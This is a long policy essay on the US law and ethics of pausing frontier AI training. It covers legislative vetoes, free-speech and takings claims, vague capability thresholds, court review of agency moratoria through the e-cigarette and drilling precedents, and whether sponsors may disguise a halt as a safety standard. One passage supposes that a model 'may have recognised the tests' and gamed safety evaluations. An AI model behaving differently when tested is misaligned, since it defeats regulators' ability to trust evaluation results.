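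Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained legislative vetoes, which let Congress delegate broad powers while keeping some control over how officials used them. His argument applies well to AI, because few legislators can foresee what evidence of safety will look like in five years. But under the majority's reasoning, Congress can reinstate a pause that the agency has lawfully ended only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the President.

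Congress can instead provide that the agency's finding takes effect only if both chambers pass a joint resolution approving it and the President signs. Such a resolution has the same legal force as a statute. The agency's finding becomes a recommendation, and either chamber can keep the pause in force by doing nothing, which achieves much of what a one-house veto was meant to do. This also removes the delegation problem, because Congress makes the final decision. But Congress could refuse to lift the ban even after researchers had met every condition.

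A resolution of disapproval works the other way. The agency's finding ends the pause unless Congress passes a law to keep it in place. If the President supports the agency, he can veto the bill, and Congress would then have to override him. Congress faces the same obstacle when it tries to end a national emergency. It could originally do so without the President's agreement, but changed the law after *Chadha*. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

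If legislators choose to require Congress's approval, they can set a deadline for the vote and bar filibusters in the Senate. These provisions aren't fully secure, because each chamber can change its own rules. A more modest option is to require the agency to report its finding to Congress 60 days before the finding takes effect, so that Congress has time to pass a new law if it objects.

### Code, weights and research

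Moving the decision from an agency to Congress solves the delegation problem, but developers could still argue that a halt violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines this argument for the training, release and study of AI models, and concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write algorithms as text, teach them in universities and discuss them. Weights are up to trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody uses them one by one to express an idea.

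The main precedent concerns Snuffle, an encryption program Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project in the 1990s. Export rules required a licence to publish it, and Bernstein complained that he could not teach the algorithm or present it at conferences. The courts sided with him, but Mark and Scher stress that the ruling is narrow and not binding. Other appeals courts have held that code can be both expressive and functional, and that the government can regulate its function more freely.

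A limit on training computation regulates a technical activity regardless of what the resulting model says, and developers could still publish and discuss their ideas. Courts would probably uphold such a limit if it served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied this kind of test when it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States, although about 170 million Americans used it.

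Developers can reasonably reply that a ban on better models restricts a tool for speaking. People use language models to write and make images, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect those outputs as the user's speech. Developers can also point to the Supreme Court's 1983 decision striking down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. The ban differs from that tax because existing models would remain available and because it would apply to a model designed for chemistry as much as to one designed for prose.

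Banning the publication of research is much riskier. A law that stops someone publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger, according to Mark and Scher. The government briefly succeeded in 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A danger that depends on what future researchers might build would be harder to prove, so a pause is safer in court if it stops large training runs but doesn't restrict the publication of papers.

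A safety standard may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than an open pause. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, allow prompt review in court and carry the burden of proof. An affirmative safety standard puts that burden on the developer, and a slow agency could leave an application unanswered for years. If a court treated the release of a model as speech, it could strike down the standard for those reasons. Mark and Scher think approval rules would probably survive, partly because of their procedural safeguards. An agency that halted development by never answering applications would lose that defence.

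Decisions about individual companies also raise a due process question, because a company that loses a licence is normally entitled to a hearing, even though a law that applies to everyone doesn't entitle each company to one. Mark and Scher consider this risk small but advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. An open pause carries a different risk, because the Constitution forbids laws that single out particular people or companies for punishment. The ban should therefore cover a class of training runs and not name OpenAI or Anthropic.

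### Compensation for a halt

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A developer could argue that a pause has taken the value of its data centers, chips and half-trained models. If it won, the usual remedy would be compensation from the government, so the pause could continue.

*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) makes such claims difficult. The agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a plan. Owners argued that the government automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land for that period. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3, partly because land recovers its value when a ban ends. Courts must instead weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.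 The Court added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special scepticism.

AI developers could argue that their property does not recover its value in the same way. A chip that sits idle for three years is close to obsolete, and rivals abroad may have overtaken a half-trained model. But the chips can still run existing models, so a training ban would not remove all their value. The Court has also written that owners of movable property, unlike owners of land, should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

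An older case is closer to an AI pause. In 1942 the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would mine metals needed for the war instead. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the order was not a taking, because the government had restricted the mines without taking possession of them. A peacetime AI pause would lack the justification of war. Seizing chips or weights could be a taking, since in 2015 the Court treated the compulsory surrender of raisins as one.

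These arguments apply whether Congress or an agency stops the work. A safety standard adds another risk, because developers must submit confidential information to show that they meet it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets are property and that the EPA could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing its data if the agency had promised to keep them confidential. An AI statute should specify from the start who may see a developer's submissions.

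### Vague terms and ageing thresholds

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it gives officials too little guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this test more strictly when the penalty is prison. Gorsuch connects vagueness with delegation because a vague law leaves police officers, judges and juries to set the policy.

"Superintelligence" is a difficult term by this standard. Sanders and Casar define it partly by comparison with human abilities, but also include systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". No test can safely establish whether a system has those capabilities, and a developer may not know what a system can do until training ends. A technique invented next year could also bring an existing model within the ban by making it easy to modify.

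The government could reply that courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate business, because companies can get advice and ask a regulator for guidance. At least some of the bill's criminal penalties also require recklessness, which would protect a developer that honestly misjudged its system. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the developer had ignored a written warning from the department. A safety standard can be just as vague, but an agency can clarify it before anyone breaks the law.

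A limit on computation avoids most of this uncertainty, because a developer can estimate the computation for a training run before starting. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years 10^26 operations would achieve what had taken 2.7 × 10^27 at the start. Congress would have to lower a limit of 10^26 to about 3.7 × 10^24 to keep the pause equally strict.

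California's legislature tried several ways of defining which models to cover in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Besides models above a computing threshold, an early version covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have caught efficient new models, but developers would have had to predict performance before training. The final version dropped that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which developers could otherwise have used to get around the limit.

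From 2027 a state agency would have set the computing threshold, with 10^26 operations remaining in force until it acted. A pause could use the same arrangement, so that the law would still have a limit if the agency did nothing. Congress would have to guide the agency, for example by telling it to keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^26 operations in 2026. Alternatively, Congress could write a schedule into the statute that cut the limit by a fixed proportion each year. This would avoid delegation and let developers know the exact limits in advance, but if algorithms improved faster than Congress expected, only another act of Congress could correct the schedule.

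## Defending a halt in court: evidence, stated reasons and delay

Even if Congress clearly authorizes an agency to refuse unproven systems, a developer whose application fails can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The developer can win without proving that its model is safe if it shows that the agency ignored important evidence, hid its real reason, changed its requirements without justification or took unreasonably long to decide. A court that rules for the developer usually sends the matter back to the agency rather than giving the developer permission to proceed, and the agency can reach the same result again with better reasons.

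### What a reviewing court asks

The modern form of arbitrary-and-capricious review comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Most planned to use belts that owners could easily detach, so in 1981 the department decided that the rule might save few lives and cancelled it. The Supreme Court held that the department had acted arbitrarily because it had never explained why it did not simply require airbags.

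Under *State Farm*, a decision normally fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooked an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to accept. The judge may not substitute their own policy. The judge looks only at the record the agency had when it decided (Feldman, 2010, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*) and disregards reasons that government lawyers think of later. An AI agency would therefore need to assemble its evidence before it refused anyone.

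Courts defer to agencies most on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court let nuclear regulators license reactors on the assumption that permanently stored waste would release no radiation, because the prediction was at the frontier of science and within the agency's expertise. An AI agency could cite that case to defend its view that existing tests cannot establish a model's safety.

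### A million refused applications

The nearest American precedent for a de facto halt is the FDA's treatment of flavored e-cigarettes. Under a 2009 law, a company can sell a new tobacco product only if it shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a standard quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* (2024). The FDA must weigh smokers who would quit or switch against people, especially teenagers, who would start. In 2016 it brought e-cigarettes under the law, and it eventually gave manufacturers until 9 September 2020 to apply.

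In 2021 the FDA counted applications from more than 500 companies to sell over 6.5 million products. Oldham (2024), a federal appeals judge, wrote in *Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* that the agency refused all one million applications for flavored products. Clissold and Koblitz (2024), in *The Most Engaging Decision You'll Read All Year*, give 55,000, which matches the number refused in the first batch in August 2021. By July 2025 the FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarette products, all tobacco or menthol flavored.

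Triton and Vapetasia, two makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids, complained that the FDA had misled them about what to submit. The agency told manufacturers in 2018 that "No specific studies are required" and in 2019 that it did not generally expect long-term studies. It also called their marketing plans, which described how they would keep products away from teenagers, "critical" to its decision. In August 2021, according to the Federalist Society, it announced that makers of flavored products needed randomized trials or studies that followed users over time. It then rejected both companies' applications without reading their marketing plans.

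In January 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the companies by 10 votes to 6. Judge Oldham, writing for the majority, accused the FDA of "regulatory switcheroos" and of sending manufacturers on a "wild goose chase". Other appeals courts had rejected similar challenges (Robinson, 2025, *Justices Side With FDA on E-Cigarettes in New Fifth Circuit Snub*).

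The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the ruling in April 2025. An agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider whether anyone seriously relied on the old position. But the Court found that the FDA had not changed position in the way the Fifth Circuit thought. The National Law Review explains that the lower court had treated ambiguous, heavily qualified guidance as a firm commitment. The guidance also separated information that the statute "requires" from information that the FDA "recommends", according to The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025). The Fifth Circuit had to reconsider whether ignoring the marketing plans was a harmless error because it had used the wrong test, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*.

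An AI agency could cite this case to show that mass refusals are not inherently arbitrary and that a statute can place the burden of proof on applicants. But the FDA could name a kind of study that might have satisfied it. A trial can compare how many smokers quit with fruit-flavored products and how many quit with tobacco-flavored ones, even if a small company cannot afford to run it. An AI agency that refused every model because no method of proof exists could not name such a study, and it would also lack the FDA's record of approving at least some products.

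The FDA's qualifications helped it in court, but their vagueness left companies unsure what would satisfy the agency. A separate doctrine, fair notice, limits an agency's power to punish people under standards they could not have known. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the FCC had announced its stricter policy only after the programmes aired. The doctrine would help an AI developer facing a fine more than one that had been refused approval and could apply again. A developer's best argument against a refusal would be that it had passed a definite test the agency had published, and that the agency had then demanded something else without explaining why.

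### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. Oil flowed from the well for almost three months. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including work on 33 wells that already had permits. The governing statute expressly allowed suspensions when drilling threatened serious harm. Hornbeck, which operates supply ships, and about 40 other companies sued on 7 June. Martin Feldman, a federal trial judge in New Orleans, blocked the moratorium on 22 June.

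Feldman did not think the department had shown how its evidence supported so broad a halt. Its safety report discussed the dangers of drilling at depths over 1,000 feet, but the order applied to depths over 500 feet. The report examined one company's accident and did not explain why every other rig was dangerous, even though most permitted rigs had since passed inspection. There was also no sign that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules. The report's summary implied that seven outside engineers had endorsed its recommendations, but five of them publicly opposed a blanket moratorium.

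The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) criticises Feldman for neglecting the emergency and Congress's express support for suspensions. The department had some evidence of a wider problem. In one study, equipment meant to cut through the drill pipe in an emergency failed on three of the six rigs tested. But the department had not explained why such results justified stopping every rig in more than 500 feet of water.

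Salazar announced within hours that he would issue a new order. Before he did, an Interior official told companies that a second moratorium was coming, and one executive took this as a warning not to spend money on restarting. The halt therefore probably continued in practice during the 20 days when the department could not enforce it. On 12 July Salazar replaced the moratorium with one of the same scope, supported by fuller reasons and much more evidence.

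Feldman found the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs, but the Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt finding. Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, reasons that the injunction barred the department from enforcing the first order but not from issuing another. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) adds that Feldman had faulted how the department reached its decision and had not found a moratorium unlawful in itself. No court made a final ruling on whether the second moratorium was lawful, because Salazar lifted it on 12 October and the challenge became moot.

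Drilling did not resume when the moratorium ended. Before the accident, the department took about two weeks on average to process a drilling permit. By February 2011, Ensco, a rig owner, had a stake in five applications that had been waiting between four and nine months. The House Natural Resources Committee Republicans called this a "de facto drilling moratorium" in *Federal Court Orders Obama Administration to Act on Stalled Deepwater Drilling Permits* (2011). Ensco argued that the delay was deliberate, while the government blamed new safety rules and a staff shortage.

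### Suing over delay

Feldman ordered the department to decide the five applications within 30 days. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but only if the law requires the agency to take that specific action. To sue an AI agency over delay, a developer would need a pending application that the agency had a duty to decide, rather than a complaint that the agency was slow in general.

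To judge whether a delay is unreasonable, courts use six considerations from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually called the TRAC factors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011) sets them out:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable in the statute, or another sign of how fast Congress expected the agency to work, can determine what is reasonable.
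- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in purely economic regulation.
- The court should consider whether speeding up one decision would disrupt more important work.
- The court should consider what interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- The court can find a delay unreasonable without finding that the agency acted improperly.

The drilling statute set no deadline for these permits, as Legal Planet's *Judge Feldman is still mad* (2011) points out. Feldman borrowed the 30-day limit that Congress had set for approving exploration plans, an earlier stage, and relied on a national policy of "expeditious" development. An AI statute that required its agency to put safety ahead of speed would give a judge much less basis for imposing a deadline.

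Staff shortages can excuse a delay if the agency is working through a queue. When the FDA fell behind on generic drugs after a scandal in that division, a court refused in 1991 to help one manufacturer because moving it forward would only push others back. Feldman distinguished that case because the drilling regulator did not seem to be deciding any of the applications the moratorium had covered, which he described as "an untended pile" rather than a queue. An understaffed AI agency would therefore be fairly safe from such suits if it decided ten safety cases a year in order, but not if it decided none.

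Agencies can also delay by repeatedly returning an application. One company in the drilling case applied in July 2010, and the department returned its application for changes in October, November and February. By May the department had approved three of the nine applications then in dispute, and the court's second main *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* ruling (2011) required decisions on the other six within 30 days. Feldman thought the lawsuit had plainly caused the approvals. Another explanation is that the department had demanded equipment to contain a deepwater blowout before it would issue permits, and the industry had recently built it.

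Feldman's orders had limited legal force. The Fifth Circuit suspended the February order in March without explanation, according to JURIST's *Fifth Circuit gives government more time to decide on offshore drilling permits* (2011). After the May ruling, the department settled by agreeing to decide the six remaining applications within 30 days, and Feldman withdrew the injunction at both sides' request. The Fifth Circuit's *Ensco Offshore Company v. Salazar* (2012) notes that this deadline covered no other applications and that the government could still defend longer reviews in future.

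If a developer wins such a case, the court can order the agency to decide but not to approve, so the agency could comply by refusing. Even a refusal would help the developer, because the agency must then give reasons that a court can review.

### The record an AI agency would need

Suppose an agency responded to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by stopping all training runs above 10^26 operations. Other developers would ask why OpenAI's failure showed their systems were dangerous. The agency would need evidence of a shared weakness, for instance that the other companies used similar containment methods and that independent testers had defeated them. It would also have to explain why the danger begins at 10^26 operations and not 10^25, or at least why 10^26 is a reasonable place to draw the line.

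The agency should consider narrower measures in writing before it rejects them. These could include requiring stronger containment, prohibiting internal use of the most capable models, or stopping only developers that failed an inspection. The agency should also explain how long the halt will last and what officials and developers must do in that time. If it consults outside experts, it should record exactly what they endorsed and consult them again if the proposal changes.

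A refusal under a safety standard needs a different record, because the agency must explain why an applicant's evidence falls short. It could say that the clean test results come from too few trials, or that the model may have recognised the tests. It would then have to explain why it will not accept weaker evidence, which aviation regulators accepted for aircraft software. The agency should read everything it asks for, including the developer's safety framework. A court will more readily believe that the agency never considered any of the applications if it treats them all identically.

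An AI agency that wants a binding list of required evidence should first publish a draft and answer comments. The final *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* ruling (2011) records that Feldman had held the department's new drilling safety requirements unlawful because it had imposed them without the required notice and comment. The FDA kept more flexibility by issuing guidance and deciding applications one by one, which the law often allows.

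Courts can act quickly, which is another reason to prepare the record early. Feldman blocked the first moratorium 15 days after Hornbeck sued. To get such an order before a full hearing, a company must show that it will probably win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that the order would serve the public interest. Lost money alone does not usually count as irreparable harm, but Feldman gave weight to rigs leaving for other countries. A developer could similarly argue that its researchers would leave and its half-trained model would soon be obsolete. The agency would answer that a catastrophe is less reversible than either, but this answer is much stronger if the agency already has evidence that the danger is real.

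### When officials say they want a halt

A court may reject a halt that good evidence supports if officials give a false reason for it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it before the Justice Department agreed. The Court accepted that the evidence could reasonably support adding the question, but ruled against him 5–4 because the reason he gave was contrived.

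Suppose an AI official writes to a colleague, "Congress won't pass a pause, so let's set the limit where nobody can meet it." If the agency then claimed it had based the limit solely on an estimate of acceptable risk, developers would cite the message to argue that the estimate was a pretext. They could also argue that the agency had pursued a goal Congress never gave it. A message that says "no developer can currently meet this limit" is much less damaging. It shows that officials foresaw a halt, as they should have, but not that they chose the limit to cause one.

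Even after the census ruling, courts ordinarily do not look into officials' private thinking without a strong showing of bad faith, and an agency may have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated reason. Much internal advice is also legally privileged. But officials cannot count on secrecy, because leaks, congressional investigations or court orders can make their messages public.

Salazar, by contrast, told a Senate subcommittee that he planned a new moratorium, and the order he later issued matched that public aim. His statement did not make the second order contempt of court. If an AI statute allows a general halt, officials who openly seek one on safety grounds likewise have no concealed purpose for developers to expose. They must still keep an open mind about individual applications. If an official promises that no model will ever pass, developers can argue that the agency decided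 each case before reading the application.

### Why an open pause avoids most of these challenges

The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to Congress. If developers challenged an open pause simply as unreasonable regulation of business, a court would ask only whether legislators could rationally have thought it served a legitimate purpose. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that such a law may rest on "rational speculation". If Congress had enacted the drilling moratorium itself, Feldman would have had no basis to demand that it justify choosing 500 feet over 1,000.

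Legislators' private motives also matter less, because courts rarely strike down an otherwise valid statute over some members' unstated purpose, although they do consider motive in cases such as racial discrimination. Developers could still raise the free speech and property claims that apply to any halt, and a speech claim could require the government to justify the pause more fully.

This protection covers only what Congress decides itself. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, developers could challenge the new department's annual changes to the computing threshold. They could also sue if the department never wrote the safety rules needed to end the pause, and would have a better chance if the statute set a deadline. Supporters of the pause might sue if the department ended it on weak evidence. If the statute itself fixed the computing limit and the end date, there would be few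 such decisions to challenge.

Congress could protect a safety standard by barring or limiting lawsuits over the agency's decisions, as it has for most export controls. Courts would probably still hear constitutional claims, but a developer might have no remedy if the agency rejected its safety case without reading it.

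## Stating the purpose openly: honesty, publicity and legitimacy

Courts rarely look into legislators' motives for passing a statute, and if Congress barred lawsuits over an agency's decisions, it would remove one of the main ways to expose a false reason for them. Whether the people who impose a halt should tell the public that it is a halt is therefore largely a moral question. Philosophers discuss it as publicity, meaning openness about a policy and the reasons for it.

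### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. A maxim fails this test if announcing it would defeat its purpose, or would provoke opposition from everyone because it threatens everyone. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced the plan, small states would unite against it, which Kant took as a sign that the plan is unjust.

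A de facto halt can depend on a maxim of this kind. Suppose the sponsors of an AI safety bill reason, "Congress would reject a ban, so we will write a condition nobody can meet and deny that it is a ban." The plan works only while enough members believe the denial. Kant also condemned politicians who word public agreements so they can later interpret them to their own advantage. The sponsors would be doing this if they let moderate colleagues take "safe" to mean an ordinary product standard while planning for the agency to demand proof of almost no risk.

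The sponsors of an open pause have already announced what it does, so they pass this part of the test. But openness does not make a measure just. Kant acknowledged that a ruler with overwhelming power need not hide anything, and a large enough majority could openly enact a pause that was unfair or foolish.

### How specifically to state the maxim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that the result of Kant's test depends on how specifically one states the maxim. Police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia without ruining it, but they can announce that they sometimes carry out surprise raids. Similarly, the sponsors' plan to deceive Congress fails the test, but "require proof of safety before dangerous work, even if nobody has it yet" passes easily. Kant gave no rule for choosing between such descriptions.

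In an example from the legal philosopher David Luban, the true purpose of courts is to keep the peace, but people accept their rulings more readily if they think the purpose is justice. Announcing the true purpose would defeat it. Yet the encyclopedia suggests a more general maxim that could be made public without defeating its purpose: if one legitimate goal is best served by letting people think you are pursuing another, let them think so. The maxim behind a covert AI halt could also be made public if its makers stated it in such general terms.

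For someone drafting a bill, it is more useful to ask who lacks information and why. Police hide the date of a raid from the suspects, but the public knows that raids happen. An AI agency could likewise state publicly that it keeps its test questions secret to prevent developers from training models to pass them. American agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a document exists, when confirming it would reveal what they are protecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers such refusals compatible with Kant's publicity test if the public can debate the grounds for them and there are procedural checks. A covert halt, however, would hide its purpose from the legislators and voters whose consent gives the measure its authority.

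Luban also suggested that when a plan cannot survive publicity, the public's reaction counts against it only if that reaction rests at least partly on morally good grounds. If people would reject a policy just because it is complicated or demanding, their reaction shows little about whether it is just. Supporters of a halt could argue that a legislator who votes no for fear of industry-funded attack advertisements gives us no reason to think a halt is wrong. But a covert halt would also let supporters avoid answering legislators who would vote no because they expect AI to cure diseases or fear falling behind China.

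Officials may think they understand the danger better than the public does. Luban (1996), in *The Publicity Principle*, traces this attitude to a tradition, going back to Plato, in which governments rely on noble lies. He replies that even if the wise are few, it doesn't follow that the few who lead are wise. Specialists know more than voters about what a safety test can establish, but they have no comparable advantage in judging how much risk a country should accept for the benefits of AI.

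### Rawls, and Gutmann and Thompson

John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose principles for their society on the assumption that everyone will know them and will know that everyone else does. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes Rawls's condition from two weaker ones. The weakest rules out a moral theory only if the theory could require everyone not to believe it. The stronger of the two rules out a theory that could require even some people not to believe it. Rawls's condition also requires that people be able to acknowledge the theory to each other in public.

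Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a society, so his condition applies to an AI bill only by analogy. It requires common knowledge, and most voters who heard about "safety testing for AI" would not realise that the bill would stop frontier training. A covert halt therefore falls short of his condition, even if its defenders argue that nothing about it is secret because the bill's text is public and any specialist can work out that no developer can prove a risk below 1 in 100,000.

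Rawls also wanted people to be able to tell what a principle requires of them and whether others are complying. A limit on computation does well by this standard, unlike a duty to be "safe". The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that good-faith effort is often enough. In Britain during the Second World War, everyone was expected to "do his bit", though nobody could have said how much sacrifice that meant. Defenders of Rawls can reply that vagueness is tolerable when the burden a duty places on people is much smaller than the good it achieves. Supporters of a halt would say that preventing a catastrophe easily meets that condition, while developers would say that nobody has shown that a halt would prevent one.

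Rawls also thought that citizens should justify the use of political power with reasons that others can reasonably be expected to accept rather than, for instance, religious doctrine. Critics object that this encourages insincerity. Suppose a legislator opposes advanced AI because she believes that only God should create minds, but argues in public only about catastrophic risk. She misleads nobody by leaving out her religious reasons if she also believes the safety argument, but her colleagues have a fair complaint if she thinks that argument is weak and makes it only to win votes.

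Fear of job losses does not raise this difficulty, because people of any religion can understand and debate it. A legislator with that concern can state it. Sanders does this to some extent in his data center bill, whose conditions for resuming construction include electricity prices and the distribution of wealth.

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson care more about whether officials actually defend a policy in public than whether they could. They argue that officials must justify a decision to the people it binds, in terms those people could accept, and that citizens must be able to challenge the justification. They accept some secrecy but think the public should be able to debate whether it is justified. On this view, sponsors who expect a safety standard to stop every frontier developer should say so before the vote. Developers and their supporters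 might still lose, but they would have had the chance to argue against the halt itself. That chance is a large part of what makes a decision legitimate to people who disagree with it.

Openness also has drawbacks. The political theorist Jon Elster argued that politicians with an audience have to replace selfish arguments with general ones, and may come to believe what they keep repeating. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union used more self-interested arguments in public than in private. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that experts at central banks, who have careers to protect, were less likely to voice dissent when their discussions would become public. An AI agency could therefore reasonably let its expert panel deliberate in private, as long as it published the panel's conclusions and the reasons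 for its own decision.

### The case for secrecy

Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* gave the classic argument for secrecy. As a utilitarian, Sidgwick held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. An act may then be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, because an open act also affects how other people behave. He compared lying with celibacy. Universal celibacy would be disastrous, but society can safely permit celibacy because most people want to marry anyway. Openly permitting useful lies, however, would weaken people's aversion to lying. Sidgwick concluded that a justified lie may need to stay secret, and that the doctrine allowing this should stay fairly secret too.

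A supporter of a covert AI halt could reason in the same way. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. If Congress would reject an open pause and a disguised one would work, misleading a few hundred legislators seems a minor wrong by comparison.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected to the society it implies, in which an elite knows the real reasons for a policy and manages everyone else through beliefs it finds useful. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that if consequences are what matter, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* replies to them by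 defending moral rules that people can teach, acknowledge openly and use to justify their conduct to each other.

Eggleston thinks the usual arguments for the publicity condition fail. One is that a secret morality is a contradiction in terms. He answers, following Samuel Scheffler, that even if "morality" means something public by definition, we can still ask whether people should follow morality or a secret principle that leads to better results.

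Eggleston is discussing which moral theories could be correct, though. Officials are in a special position because they hold power that voters and legislators have lent them for stated purposes. Someone can accept that a true moral theory might tell people not to believe it and still think that a bill's sponsor should not deceive the colleagues whose votes would make it law.

The argument for a covert AI halt is weak even on Sidgwick's terms. He allowed the most questionable acts only where people could expect nearly complete secrecy. Sponsors, staff and agency officials would all have to stay quiet for years, while developers noticed that nobody ever met the safety standard. If the plan came out, Congress might repeal the law, and legislators would suspect even genuine later safety bills of being disguised bans. The calculation of 80 million lives leaves out these harms. It also depends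 on the sponsors being right about the size of the danger and right that an honest bill would fail. They might learn that they were wrong about either if they argued for the halt openly.

### Laws that demand the impossible

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller raised a different objection to standards that no one can meet. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he described an imaginary king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. One is commanding things his subjects cannot do. Fuller thought that a complete failure in any one of these ways would produce something that should not be called a legal system.

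Fuller considered the reply that a good teacher sometimes asks students for more than they can achieve so that they try harder. But the teacher can praise them for getting part of the way. When people break an impossible law, an official must either punish them for something they could not help or ignore the violation, which weakens respect for the law. The 1975 car emission limits could have led to this choice if the EPA had not suspended them.

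But a licence condition usually doesn't require anything impossible, because people can comply by not doing the licensed activity. A law that reserves surgery for qualified doctors does not wrong someone who can't get into medical school, since she can obey it by not operating. Similarly, a developer that cannot prove its next model is safe can obey the law by not training it. Fuller made a similar point about a contractor who must pay for any blasting damage, however careful he is. The contractor can take that cost into account and decide not to blast.

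This reply is convincing for models that nobody has trained yet, but less so for models already released. A developer that has published a model's weights can't retrieve every copy, so a law that punished the developer for failing to prove the model safe would demand the impossible. A drafter can avoid this problem by applying the standard only to new training and new releases.

Another of Rex's failures is a bigger problem for a de facto halt. Fuller required officials to apply the rules they have announced. If a statute promises permission to any developer that shows its model is safe, but officials have privately decided to approve none, they are not applying the announced rule. Developers may also spend years and large sums on applications that officials know are hopeless. But officials who honestly apply a very strict standard meet Fuller's requirement, even if they never approve anyone.

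### What lawmakers expect and what they say

The same statutory wording can be honest or deceptive, depending on what its sponsors believe and what they tell others. They might expect a halt and announce it, perhaps with a finding in the bill itself:

"Congress finds that no developer can currently meet this standard, and expects training above the threshold to stop until one can."

This finding makes the purpose of a safety standard as clear as that of an open pause, so opponents know what they are voting on. It would also strengthen the agency's authority in court, though it would probably lose some votes.

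The sponsors might instead expect a halt and deny it. A sponsor who believes no company can meet the standard might tell the Senate, "This bill bans nothing. Responsible companies have nothing to fear." The first sentence is literally true, since the bill forbids nothing outright, but the sponsor wants listeners to conclude that development will continue. This is the measure that fails Kant's test. It is also tempting, because its supporters can later blame the agency or the developers for the halt.

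Many sponsors who expect their bill to halt frontier AI development would probably not say so. Such a sponsor is only slightly more honest than one who denies it, because the halt would be the bill's most important effect and any colleague deciding how to vote would want to know about it. Sponsors can leave out minor effects without deceiving anyone, since no legislator can list every effect of a bill.

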